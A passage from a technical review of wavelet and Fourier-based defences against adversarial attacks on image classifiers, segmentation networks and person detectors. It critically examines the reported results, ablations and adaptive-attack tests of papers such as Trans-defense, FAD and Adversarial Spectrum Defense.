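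*A Novel Approach for Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Image Classification* removes more, discarding every detail coefficient of a two-level DWT and keeping only one-sixteenth of the coefficients. It adds the resulting images to the clean CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy on filtered images does not guarantee robustness, though. PGD still defeated the network that Huang and colleagues had trained only on low frequencies. *Trans-defense* also retrains the classifier, but on the output of a denoiser that learns which wavelet detail to keep.

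## Purifiers that learn what to keep in each band

Shrinkage depends only on the size of each coefficient. Suppose two coefficients in the same band have the value 3, one from a dog's fur and the other from an attacker. Any hard threshold will either delete both or keep both. Neighbouring coefficients might distinguish them, because fur gives similar values over a whole region and an outline gives a row of large ones. A neural network can learn such patterns from examples, so some recent purifiers replace the fixed threshold with a trained filter. This should make the second premise easier to satisfy, since the filter can keep the detail that the classifier uses.

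### A denoiser with a wavelet branch

Instead of deleting the detail bands, which would cost clean accuracy, the denoiser in *Trans-defense* takes in the detail alongside the image and learns how to combine the two:

1. A transformer block extracts features from the attacked image.
2. A one-level DWT splits the image into four sub-bands. The denoiser adds LH, HL and HH together, enlarges the sum to the size of the image, and extracts features from it with a transformer block.
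3. Cross-attention joins the two sets of features. The image features supply "queries" and the detail features supply "keys" and "values". The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value passes through.
4. LL takes the place of the image, and the first three steps repeat at half the original size and then at a quarter.
5. Further blocks merge the results from the three scales into a purified image.

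Adding the three detail bands loses some information. With Haar filters, the inverse formula gives HL + LH + HH = 2*a* − LL, so the sum depends only on how far the upper-left pixel of each block differs from the block's average. An attacker who subtracts 4 from the upper-right pixel and adds 4 to the lower-left one leaves the sum unchanged. The denoiser can still find that change in the image, but the wavelet branch doesn't help.

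The denoiser trains on pairs of attacked and clean images. Its loss measures only pixel error and doesn't involve the classifier. In a second phase, the denoiser stays fixed while the classifier retrains on attacked images that the denoiser has processed.

The tests used ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and the handwritten digits of MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation limit was 0.15 in training and 0.05 in testing, or about 38 and 13 on the 0–255 scale. An undefended ResNet-34 classified 92.11% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 1.31% under MI-FGSM, a version of BIM with momentum. With defences, its accuracy under attack was:

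| Defence on CIFAR-10 | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 61.71% | 64.81% | 58.75% | 63.25% |
| Denoiser | 71.71% | 74.81% | 68.75% | 73.25% |
| Denoiser and retrained classifier | 84.06% | 83.29% | 83.95% | 83.91% |

On the easier datasets, the full defence reached 98.4–98.8% (MNIST) and 88.5–89.3% (Fashion-MNIST).

All four figures in the middle row of the table are exactly 10.00 points above those for adversarial training, and the paper doesn't explain why. Across the three datasets, 10 of the 12 differences between these two defences are whole numbers, which would be very unlikely if the measurements were independent. Until someone reproduces the experiment, it is safer not to rely on the comparison between the denoiser with and without retraining.

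Even if the results are accurate, they give little evidence about whether wavelets help, because no experiment removes the wavelet branch. The paper does vary the number of attention heads, the parallel comparisons that each block makes. Going from one head to four raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images by 18 to 24 points, so the network's general capacity matters a great deal.

The second premise also remains untested here. The paper reports "clean accuracy" for the undefended classifier but not for clean images that have gone through the denoiser. The attackers appear to have been oblivious to the denoiser, since the paper describes no attack that takes it into account. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so an attacker who had it could compute gradients through both the denoiser and the classifier. Mustafa and colleagues' defence lost most of its accuracy under one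 such attack.

### Gating the bands inside a segmentation network

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, put the filter inside the network itself. Their network outlines nodules and tumours in medical scans by deciding for every pixel whether it belongs to the lesion. The usual measure of success is the Dice score,

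$$\frac{2\,|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|},$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels that the network marks and $G$ the set that experts marked. It is 100% when the two coincide and 0% when they don't overlap.

The filter applies a one-level Haar transform, keeps LL as it is and sets HH to zero. It multiplies each coefficient in LH and HL by a learned gate between 0 and 1, then inverts the transform. In one version, the gate depends on the coefficient itself:

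$$\hat c = \frac{c}{1+e^{-wc}},$$

where $c$ is the coefficient and $w$ a learned weight (for a greyscale image, one weight per band). With $w = 1$, a coefficient of 3 becomes 2.86 and a coefficient of −3 becomes −0.14. Unlike a threshold, this gate can keep edges that go from dark to light and suppress those that go from light to dark. A simpler version learns a single gate value for each band.

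Lu and colleagues justify the treatment of HH partly on the grounds that their images are ultrasound scans, which contain speckle, a grainy noise that tends to fill the detail bands. HH is particularly sensitive to speckle. The second premise is more plausible for a band full of speckle than for one that holds the fur or fabric in a photograph.

To see which band the network could spare, they deleted one band at a time. The figures are apparently for clean images, since the best of them equals the full method's clean score on lung scans:

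| Filter | Dice score |
|---|---|
| No wavelet filter | 86.4% |
| LL deleted | 86.6% |
| LH or HL deleted | 87.0% or 86.9% |
| HH deleted | 87.3% |

Deleting HH gave the best result, but the whole range is only 0.9 points. No version keeps all four bands, so the experiment doesn't show that deleting HH is better than leaving it in. Even without the coarse image, the versions in the first two rows score close to the others, because the network starts by adding features of the *unfiltered* image to those of the filtered one. Whatever the filter deletes, including any perturbation in HH, still reaches the network through the unfiltered image.

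The complete method has two other components. One is a block that combines features over several widths and heights. The other adds small Gaussian noise to the network's internal features during training, and is switched off afterwards. Lu and colleagues added the components one at a time to a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, and tested each stage on thyroid ultrasound:

| Network | Clean | PGD, L-infinity | PGD, L2 |
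|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 86.1% | 40.6% | 68.5% |
| With multi-scale block | 88.5% | 50.2% | 76.3% |
| With noise in training as well | 88.2% | 62.8% | 83.3% |
| With wavelet filter as well | 89.1% | 65.4% | 86.4% |

Training noise produced the large rise under the L-infinity attack, from 50.2% to 62.8%. The wavelet filter then added 2.6 points, about a tenth of the total improvement over the plain U-Net. It also added 0.9 points on clean images, so filtering did no visible harm in this network. This only weakly supports the second premise, since the network could still use the unfiltered image.

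On lung scans, the full method raised the Dice score from the U-Net's 37.6% to 69.5% under L-infinity PGD, and from 35.3% to 71.8% under SSAH, an attack that concentrates on high frequencies. Scores on liver scans were lower, rising from 21.8% to 48.8%. The filter is a differentiable layer, so a PGD attack on the complete network takes it into account. This makes the test tougher than the one in *Trans-defense*, but how much tougher is unclear because the paper doesn't state the size limit for PGD. With adversarial training, the method scored 87.1% on attacked lung scans, almost the same as the 87.3% it scored on clean scans without that training. This could be because the defence is strong or because the attack was weak.

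### Diffusion purification

The purifiers so far try to recover the detail of the clean image. A diffusion model can instead invent new detail. It is a generative network that learns to remove Gaussian noise from images, step by step, until it can produce a realistic picture from noise alone. For purification, the defender first adds noise to the possibly attacked image $x'$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x'+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,z,$$

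where $z$ is Gaussian noise and $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The model then runs its denoising steps from $x_t$ back to a clean-looking image, which goes to the classifier. On the scale from −1 to 1 that such models usually use, a perturbation of 8/255 changes a pixel by 0.063. With $a_t = 0.9$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as much, so the exact pattern of the perturbation is hard to make out.

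The defender has to add enough noise to disrupt the perturbation, but too much can make the model rebuild an image of the wrong class, which *NADD* (2026) calls purification error. With DiffPure, an early diffusion purifier, raising the noise level from 0.2 to 0.3 increased ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under PGD from 40.63% to 48.24%. At 0.4, accuracy fell to 41.67% under attack and from 72.85% to 61.71% on clean images.

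This procedure already acts by scale, although it uses no frequency transform. Because the noise has a flat spectrum, it masks a photograph's finest detail first. The model has to generate much of that detail again, while the coarse structure largely survives. Many purifiers also start by resizing the input to 256 × 256 pixels. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) lists this step as part of the usual pipeline, with cutting the image into tiles as the alternative. Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 pixels to 256 removes roughly the detail in levels 1 and 2 before any noise is added.

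### Guiding diffusion with Fourier amplitude and phase

Noise also damages the coarse structure, where perturbations are weakest relative to the image. Pei, Ma and colleagues (*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, 2025) therefore keep the input's low frequencies and generate the rest with the diffusion model. They use the Fourier transform rather than wavelets. The transform gives each wave an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position).

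Pei and colleagues compared clean and attacked images across several networks and attacks, and found that the damage to both amplitude and phase increased with frequency. For phase, a perturbation with a flat spectrum would do this, since the same addition shifts a weak wave further than a strong one. The noise of the diffusion process behaves in the same way. To a first approximation, they give the variance of the phase shift as

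$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-1/r^2}}-1,$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the image's amplitude to the noise's at that frequency. A wave ten times as strong as the noise typically shifts by about 4 degrees, and one twice as strong by about 23 degrees.

Their purifier adds noise as usual and then changes each denoising step:

1. The model estimates the clean image from the current noisy one.
2. A Fourier transform gives the amplitudes and phases of this estimate and of the original input.
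3. Below a cutoff frequency, the input's amplitudes replace those of the estimate.
4. Below a second cutoff, the estimate's phases must stay within a fixed distance of the input's. If the input has a phase of 40 degrees and the permitted distance is 10, an estimate of 55 degrees becomes 50, while one of 45 stays as it is.
5. The inverse transform turns the result back into an image, from which the purifier draws the next, slightly less noisy state.

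The purifier lets the phases differ from the input more than it lets the amplitudes, because perturbations affect phase at all frequencies. Copying the input's phases exactly would also copy part of the attack.

Pei and colleagues attacked their purifier with full knowledge of it. They averaged gradients over 20 random runs and used a substitute to approximate the gradient of the denoising process. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for WideResNet-28-10, a wide convolutional network, with perturbations limited to an L-infinity norm of 8/255. The third row shows results for a purifier by Lee and Kim, to which the new method adds the frequency steps.

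| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (best under AutoAttack) | 88.54% | 65.93% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 56.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| Pei and colleagues | 92.19% | 59.39% | 77.35% |

The new method has the highest clean accuracy, and it beats the other two purifiers under both attacks. But its worst-case accuracy across the two attacks is 59.39%, compared with 63.38% for adversarial training. The tests used 512 images, so each figure near 60% has a standard error of about two points. On ImageNet, however, under PGD with a limit of 4/255, the purifier reached 59.77% (71.88% on clean images), while the best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 39.11%.

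An ablation separates the contributions of amplitude and phase:

| Low frequencies taken from the input | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.79% | 71.68% |
| Amplitude | 89.07% | 77.35% |
| Phase | 91.41% | 76.17% |
| Both | 92.19% | 77.35% |

Either constraint alone improves robustness by about five points but reduces clean accuracy somewhat. Using both keeps the robustness gain without reducing clean accuracy. This is better evidence for frequency guidance than *Trans-defense* offers for its wavelet branch, because the rest of the purifier stays the same. It would be more convincing if the comparison had used PGD, which was the stronger attack on this method.

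A wavelet version could keep LL in much the same way, but it would have no phase to hold within a range, because the coefficients of an orthonormal DWT with real filters have only a size and a sign. The Fourier cutoffs apply to the whole picture, whereas a wavelet filter could treat parts of the image differently, for example by keeping the fine detail of a face while the model replaces that of the wall behind it. Pei and colleagues compared their method with other diffusion purifiers and with adversarial training, so their results don't show whether a Fourier or wavelet version would work better.

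Other diffusion purifiers already vary the treatment by image region or frequency. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* describes one, Divide-and-Conquer, that uses a noise level of 0.4 in the region that matters most to the network and 0.2 elsewhere. *MANI-Pure* (2025) keeps the amplitude and phase steps of Pei and colleagues and also adjusts the initial noise. It divides the input's Fourier spectrum into bands and uses the average magnitude in each to weight the noise.

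Any method that preserves the coarse part of an attacked image, whether as LL or as low Fourier frequencies, also preserves much of any perturbation there. Anshumaan and colleagues found that perturbations aimed at LL were highly effective on Tiny ImageNet. The attacks in Pei and colleagues' tests could also perturb the coarse part, so the results should reflect some of this weakness if the approximate gradients were good enough to expose it.

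### Attackers who know a learned purifier

Those gradients are the main uncertainty in all such results, and Pei and colleagues say that computing them quickly and accurately remains difficult. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) shows that poor gradients can make a defense look much stronger than it is. It tested purifiers that compress and decompress an image with a neural network, using ImageNet, ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 4/255. One of them, Hyperprior, kept 78.84% accuracy under PGD with full access to the compressor. When the attack instead used gradients from a second network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

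Accuracy also depends on the number of attack steps. A compressor called CRDR kept 36.10% accuracy under PGD with 10 steps and 19.22% with 400. Pei and colleagues limited some of their ImageNet attacks to 20 steps because each step takes so much computation. Räber and colleagues found that Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier needs over an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, while CRDR needs 1.5 seconds. In a small test, they reduced the diffusion purifier's accuracy to about 20% with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

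CRDR also tests the second premise unusually directly, because one setting controls how much realistic detail it invents. The classifier got 46.14% of clean images right with the low setting and 62.02% with the high setting. Under the 400-step attack, its accuracy was 7.68% and 19.22%, respectively. The classifier did better with the invented detail even though that detail was not in the original photograph. A purifier may therefore be able to discard fine detail that a classifier relies on, as long as it substitutes something plausible. However, when Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained networks, accuracy fell every time.

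Purifiers seldom restore the clean image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested simple filters, JPEG and diffusion models, none of them based on wavelets, and suggest in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation. An attacker who knows the defense can look for changes that survive it. When Räber and colleagues attacked the compressors with full access, the perturbations mainly followed the edges of objects. A photograph's detail coefficients are already large at edges, so a learned filter that preserves those coefficients can also preserve the attack.

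## Detectors that measure wavelet coefficients

A detector only has to identify images that contain more fine detail than they should, whereas a purifier has to separate the perturbation from the edges it follows. Detectors that measure wavelet coefficients depend heavily on the third premise, that clean images resemble one another in the measured bands.

### The energy of the HH band

The simplest detector of this kind computes the mean squared coefficient of the finest HH band,

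$$T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i^2,$$

and flags the image if $T$ exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender computes $T$ for many clean images and picks, for example, the value that only 1% of them exceed. HH is a sensible band to start with because photographs tend to have little energy there.

Suppose the HH coefficients of every clean image are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and the same known variance $\sigma^2$. Then $T$ has mean $\sigma^2$ and standard error $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$. A 224 × 224 image has 12,544 HH coefficients at level 1, so the standard error is 1.26% of $\sigma^2$. A perturbation that is unrelated to the image's detail and adds 5% to the variance raises $T$ by about four standard errors. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch 94% of such perturbations, and its AUC would be 0.997.

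The detector would then respond to changes far too small to see. If the clean variance is 10 on the 0–255 scale, a 5% increase is 0.5. A perturbation with a flat spectrum adds that much when it changes the pixels by a root-mean-square of 0.7 grey levels.

Real coefficients are not Gaussian. For the peaked distribution that Mallat fitted, with $\beta = 1.14$, the standard error rises to about 1.8% of $\sigma^2$, so the same perturbation shifts the measured variance by only 2.8 standard errors. The band also holds fewer independent values than coefficients, because the large coefficients cluster along edges. A larger image would offset both effects, because the standard error falls as the number of coefficients grows.

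### A wall and a lawn

The most harmful assumption is that all clean images have the same variance. Suppose the HH coefficients of a painted wall have a variance of 1 and those of a lawn have a variance of 64. To accept lawns, the defender has to set the threshold above 64, say at 70. A flat-spectrum perturbation that shifts every pixel by 2 grey levels adds about 4 to the variance. This raises $T$ for the wall from 1 to 5, an increase of more than 300 standard errors, but 5 is still far below 70. The detector would flag the wall only if an attacker changed the pixels by more than 8 grey levels.

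Measuring more coefficients makes the variance estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between scenes. Quadrupling the number of pixels halves the estimate's standard error, but the coefficients for a lawn still have 64 times the variance of those for a wall.

A simple model shows how quickly the spread between images ruins the detector. Let the logarithm of the clean variance follow a Gaussian distribution across images with standard deviation $\tau$, and let the perturbation have relative energy $r$ in the band. The scores of clean and attacked images then differ on average by

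$$d=\frac{\ln(1+r)}{\sqrt{\tau^2+2/n}}$$

standard deviations, and the AUC is approximately $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. The table gives the AUC for the 5% perturbation and for one with a relative energy of 1.39, roughly what the wavelet-packet measurements of Zhang, Zeng and colleagues implied for the highest frequencies.

| Variance of a clean image one standard deviation above the typical one | AUC, r = 0.05 | AUC, r = 1.39 |
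|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| 1.1 times as large | 0.64 | 1.000 |
| 2 times as large | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 4 times as large | 0.51 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the wall and the lawn are three standard deviations apart. A perturbation with more energy than the image in this band gives an AUC of only 0.67, although it would count as a clear success under the first premise.

A defender can reduce the spread by comparing wavelet levels within each image. In a photograph with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, the mean squared coefficient at level 1 is a quarter of that at level 2, whatever the photograph shows. If the wall has values of 1 and 4 at these levels, a flat perturbation that adds 4 to both gives 5 and 8, so the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.63. For the lawn, 64 and 256 become 68 and 260, so the ratio rises only to 0.26. Clean photographs vary more than that, since a spectral exponent of 1.5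 gives a ratio of 0.35 and an exponent of 2.5 gives 0.18. A detector that uses the ratio can therefore find the attack on the wall but not the one on the lawn. It is also reliable only if nobody has resized or compressed the picture, since either can change the balance between the levels.

### Learning to recognise a perturbation

A defender can train a neural network to tell clean images from attacked ones instead of choosing such ratios by hand. The detector in *FAD* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) first amplifies an image's fine detail by applying a one-level Haar transform, doubling every coefficient in the three detail bands, and inverting the transform. A 16-layer network then sorts the resulting image into one of four classes: clean, or attacked with a perturbation of L2 norm 1, 2 or 8.

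They amplified the detail because the average Fourier spectra of 3,000 clean images and their attacked versions differed most at high frequencies. But doubling the coefficients multiplies the image's detail and the perturbation's by the same factor, so it cannot change their relative energy in any band. At most, it makes the pattern easier for a network to learn.

Yang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 with AutoAttack. They trained the detector on the original and attacked versions of 3,224 images from ten ImageNet classes, choosing only images for which the attack had succeeded, and tested it on another 410 images selected in the same way. The weakest attacks changed the images very little. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, their L2 norm of 1 is a root-mean-square change of 0.66 grey levels across the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image.

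Yang and colleagues ran the same images through SpectralDefense, a detector that Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues introduced in 2021. It takes the Fourier transform of the whole image and passes the magnitudes to a logistic regression, which flags the image if a weighted sum of the magnitudes is high enough. Both detectors were trained on clean images and AutoAttack images made against ResNet-34. In the lower half of the table, the attacks targeted a different network, GoogLeNet.

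| Share of images flagged | FAD | SpectralDefense |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images (false positives) | 0% | 36.3% |
| AutoAttack on ResNet-34, L2 norm 1 | 99.8% | 40.5% |
| AutoAttack on ResNet-34, L2 norm 2 | 100% | 50.0% |
| AutoAttack on ResNet-34, L2 norm 8 | 100% | 97.3% |
| Clean images in the GoogLeNet test (false positives) | 0.4% | 33.9% |
| AutoAttack on GoogLeNet, L2 norm 1 | 0.5% | 35.1% |
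| AutoAttack on GoogLeNet, L2 norm 2 | 2.3% | 37.2% |
| AutoAttack on GoogLeNet, L2 norm 8 | 99.8% | 74.7% |

SpectralDefense did little better than chance against the weakest attack on ResNet-34, flagging 40.5% of attacked images and 36.3% of clean ones. The third premise probably explains this. A weighted sum can subtract coarse magnitudes from fine ones so that they cancel for an image with a typical spectrum. But in a highly detailed image, such as a photo of a lawn, even a slight departure from that spectrum leaves a remainder larger than the perturbation.

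FAD did far better on the same images. It flagged none of the 410 clean images, though its true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.7%. It caught at least 98% of FGSM and PGD images at every strength, although it was trained only on AutoAttack. It caught 71.8% of C&W images, fewer than the 81.4% caught by a detector that compares the classifier's labels before and after filtering.

The GoogLeNet results suggest that FAD does not simply measure the amount of fine detail. At the same L2 norm of 1, FAD caught 99.8% of the perturbations made against ResNet-34 and 0.5% of those made against GoogLeNet. A difference in spectrum might explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it. FAD has probably learned the patterns that attacks on ResNet-34 produce. That would let it avoid the problem of the wall and the lawn, since neither contains those patterns, but it also means that a defender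 needs a new detector for every classifier.

Yang and colleagues attribute the success at the highest strength to networks trained for the same task having similar decision boundaries. They also write that SpectralDefense detects the weak GoogLeNet attacks better than FAD, with rates above 34%. But SpectralDefense also flagged 33.9% of the clean images in that test, so its advantage comes almost entirely from false alarms.

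Two more of their experiments fit this interpretation. When they trained the detector on images with Gaussian noise instead of attacks, it assigned the correct strength to only 5.4% of AutoAttack images at an L2 norm of 1, and to 76.6% at a norm of 8. The original detector caught only 0.7% of FGSM attacks against a segmentation network at every strength. After retraining on such attacks, it caught 96–99%, with a false positive rate of 5.8%.

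Yang and colleagues also tested perturbations with an L-infinity limit, and FAD detected more than 99% of them at limits from 1/255 to 8/255. They report L2 norms of 32 to 60 for these images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 1/255 permits a perturbation norm of at most 1.52, so either the units differ or the conversion is wrong. This makes it hard to compare perturbation strengths between the two experiments.

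The wavelet step contributed little to the detector's accuracy. The detector classified 99.63% of images correctly with it and 99.39% without any transform. The difference is about four of the 1,640 test inputs, and Yang and colleagues kept the best of five training runs for each setting, so it could easily be due to chance. A different wavelet did slightly worse than no transform (99.21%), and separating the frequencies with a Fourier transform reduced accuracy to 96.65%. The amplification made a large difference only when they replaced their own network with VGG16, an older convolutional design, whose accuracy rose from 49.70% to 95.49%.

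With all level-1 detail removed, the detector still reached 95.79% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four classes. LL can therefore supply most of the information used for detection. This agrees with the earlier evidence that perturbations extend over all scales, and it means that attackers would find it harder to evade the detector by avoiding the finest bands.

Yang and colleagues ran PGD against FAD with full knowledge of the detector. When the attacker chose the class that the detector should output, the detection rate fell to 0% at L2 norms of 1, 2 and 8. When the attacker only tried to make the detector err in any way, the rates were 100%, 3.9% and 0%, respectively. Yang and colleagues describe these as attacks on the detector. A real attacker must also fool the classifier with the same perturbation, which may require a larger change. Even so, the 0% rate at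 the smallest norm suggests that FAD offers little protection against an attacker who knows it.

### Iris recognition

The third premise is more plausible when all the clean images show the same thing. An iris recognition system photographs only eyes, from close up, so its clean images don't range from walls to lawns. Eyelashes and reflections still differ from one picture to the next. But if the variance of a typical clean image differed from the average by only 10%, as in the second row of the AUC table, the HH detector would almost perfectly separate clean images from those with perturbations of relative energy 1.39.

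*Defending Against Adversarial Iris Examples Using Wavelet Decomposition* (Soleymani et al., 2019) describes detectors that split an iris image into 16 bands, the number that two levels of a Haar wavelet packet decomposition produce. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, then processes each band. Because it has learned to reproduce normal iris bands, a large reconstruction error suggests that an attacker has altered the band. The system drops the bands with the largest errors and flags the image if this changes the classifier's label.

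This design relies on clean iris images resembling one another. The autoencoder measures how far each wavelet band departs from that of a normal iris, so the defender doesn't have to assume in advance that attacks lie in the HH band. Soleymani and colleagues did not test the detectors against an attacker who knew about them and could try to keep the autoencoder's errors small.

Meenakshi and Maragatham (2021), in *A Self Supervised Defending Mechanism Against Adversarial Iris Attacks*, combine wavelet bands with a U-Net denoiser. Three bands go through layers trained to remove adversarial perturbations, and the fourth through layers trained to remove random noise. They cite earlier work which found that the low and low-to-middle frequencies of iris images hold most of the information that identifies a person. If that is right, the second premise is also safer to assume for irises than for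 photographs in general.

They describe their system as detecting attacks from reconstruction error, but they report classification accuracy, which reveals neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate. On the CASIA-Iris V4 dataset, their classifier identified 98.01% of clean images correctly. The table shows what the attacks did to it:

| Attack | No defence | With the wavelet denoiser |
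|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.24% | 92.24% |
| BIM | 86.70% | 86% |
| DeepFool | 93.83% | 94.8% |

The attacks did little harm, so the defence had little to repair, and accuracy under BIM fell slightly. Meenakshi and Maragatham conclude that their method outperforms earlier defences, for which they list figures between 34% and 84%, including 81.65% for Soleymani and colleagues' defence against FGSM. But their classifier scored higher than all of these without any defence. The earlier figures come from other data, so the comparison doesn't establish which defence is better. Meenakshi and Maragatham later published a second wavelet method for detecting adversarial iris images, *AdvIris* (2022).

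In theory, a wavelet detector is therefore most likely to work in iris recognition, but the accuracy figures can't confirm this. To confirm it, a study would need to report false positives on irises from new people and new cameras, since a change of camera could shift the detail bands of every clean image.

### Perturbations confined to a region

Some attacks alter only part of the image. Someone who wants to hide from a surveillance camera can hold up a printed patch or wear a patterned shirt, but can't change the rest of the picture. These patterns are usually easy to see, and the attacker limits the area of the change instead of its norm.

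The HH detector detects such an attack poorly because it averages over the whole band. Suppose a patch covers 1% of a 224 × 224 image, or 125 of the 12,544 HH coefficients, and doubles the variance there. The average over the band rises by only 1%, which is less than one standard error even in the ideal case where all clean images have the same variance. For the patch's 125 coefficients alone, the standard error is 12.6%, so a doubling is an increase of nearly eight standard errors. A defender who checks a hundred regions of this size has to raise the threshold to about 3.7 standard errors to keep the false positive rate for the whole image near 1%, but the patch still exceeds that threshold.

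A wavelet detector can search in this way, but it can still mistake natural texture for an adversarial patch. Even within one photograph, a strip of grass beside a wall has the same excess of detail as a patch would.

### Adversarial Spectrum Defense

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, protect networks that find people in a picture and draw a box around each one. They compared adversarial patterns with 16 ordinary image patches and found that the adversarial ones had larger Haar coefficients at levels 1 to 5. Sixteen patches are too few to show how much ordinary clothing varies, but the difference led to a method called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD):

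1. ASD converts the image to greyscale and applies a Haar transform with up to three levels.
2. At each position in level $j$, it combines the three detail coefficients into one intensity, $F_j=\sqrt{\mathrm{LH}^2+\mathrm{HL}^2+\mathrm{HH}^2}$, and averages $F_j$ over a neighbourhood of 3 × 3 positions. Printed patterns cover continuous areas, so the averaging removes isolated peaks.
3. It marks every position where the average exceeds $2^{j-1}\theta$, with $\theta = 0.17$ for brightness from 0 to 1. The threshold doubles with each level because Haar coefficients do too.
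4. It enlarges the masks from all levels to the size of the image and merges them, so a pixel is suspect if any level marks it.
5. It blurs the suspect pixels and passes the image to the network.
6. It repeats the process with zero, one, two and three levels, and combines the boxes that the network draws on the four versions.

The last step deals with people at different distances. Blurring three levels of detail may affect the pattern on a nearby shirt but the entire outline of someone far away, which would hide that person. The version with zero levels blurred is the original image, so the network always receives one copy that ASD hasn't changed.

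The threshold is high. A black-and-white edge that falls inside a column of 2 × 2 blocks gives those blocks an intensity of 1 at level 1. These blocks fill three of the nine positions in each neighbourhood along the edge, so the average intensity is 0.33 and ASD blurs the edge. An edge with half as much contrast gives an average of 0.167, just below the threshold. The checkerboard of +4 and −4 in the earlier sky example would give an intensity of only 8/255, or 0.03.

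Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that the limit of $2^j\varepsilon$ on a single Haar coefficient also holds for the combined intensity. The combined intensity can exceed the threshold only if $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\theta/2$, or about 22 on the 0–255 scale, so the usual small perturbations cannot trigger ASD on their own. The team combines ASD with an adversarially trained network, which should resist the perturbations that are too weak for ASD to detect.

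The third premise matters less to ASD than to a detector that rejects images. Bold stripes on an ordinary shirt will often exceed the threshold, but the network can recognise a person without them, as Zhang, Chang and colleagues point out. They give no false positive rate for the masks. On the Inria photographs of people, ASD did not reduce accuracy on clean images. On COCO, which contains many kinds of objects, a stricter measure of accuracy fell from 0.374 to 0.349, so blurring seems to reduce accuracy more when the network has to find things other than people.

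The main tests used Faster R-CNN, a standard network for finding objects. The score is average precision, which is high when the network finds all the people and draws few boxes elsewhere. AdvPatch is a flat printed patch, AdvTshirt is a patch on a shirt, AdvTexture is a repeating pattern over all the clothing, and AdvCaT is a camouflage pattern. NumbOD is the usual kind of faint perturbation. For this table, Zhang, Chang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the defence.

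| Attack | No defence | ASD | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvPatch | 37.0% | 58.8% | 55.5% | 88.0% |
| AdvTshirt | 8.9% | 60.2% | 9.6% | 62.0% |
| AdvTexture | 0.2% | 15.9% | 29.1% | 70.1% |
| AdvCaT | 0.3% | 4.7% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| NumbOD | 12.3% | 18.5% | 93.3% | 93.2% |

ASD provides nearly all of the protection against AdvTshirt, while adversarial training provides nearly all of it against NumbOD. Against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, combining the two works far better than using either alone. Zhang, Chang and colleagues found that a patch needs larger wavelet coefficients to fool an adversarially trained network, which makes it easier for ASD to find. ASD alone gave almost no protection against camouflage, whose four fixed colours limit its contrast.

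The combination averaged 68.7% over the four printed patterns, compared with 47.0% for the best of the other defences using the same adversarially trained network. The advantage was about as large on a second network, FCOS, but smaller on a third, YOLOv8. The 10.15-point margin over earlier defences that the paper claims for YOLOv8 is actually the margin over adversarial training alone. On YOLOv8, LGS, a defence that detects large brightness gradients, averaged 53.1% to ASD's 57.8%, and it beat ASD on camouflage.

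Replacing the wavelet transform with a Fourier transform or a DCT of the whole image reduced the score against AdvPatch from 88.0% to about 55%, the same as adversarial training without ASD. ASD must locate a pattern before blurring it, and the individual coefficients of a whole-image transform don't show where the pattern is. The experiment doesn't rule out a DCT on 8 × 8 blocks, because each block's coefficients describe only that part of the image.

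### Attackers who know about ASD

Zhang, Chang and colleagues tried three ways of designing AdvPatch to account for ASD. The first follows the gradient through both the blurring and the network. The second adds a penalty for large wavelet coefficients to the attack's objective. The third confines the patch's pixel values to a range of width $\theta$ around mid-grey, which keeps every intensity at or below the threshold.

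| Attacker's method | ASD | ASD and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious to ASD | 83.8% | 93.2% |
| Gradient through the defence | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Penalty on coefficients | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Limited contrast | 58.8% | 92.7% |

Limiting the patch's contrast was the most effective attack on ASD alone. The resulting patches had smaller coefficients than ordinary image patches, so no threshold on these intensities could have separated them from clean pictures. The fourth premise clearly fails here. However, the same restriction made the patch nearly harmless to the adversarially trained network, so an attacker facing both defences has to compromise between evading ASD and fooling the network.

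These tests are more thorough than those of most detectors, but they omit some obvious options. A hard threshold has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the first method provides a useful gradient for fooling the network through the blur but not for escaping the mask. The second method pushes the pattern out of the mask but uses only one penalty weight, which a stronger attack might vary.

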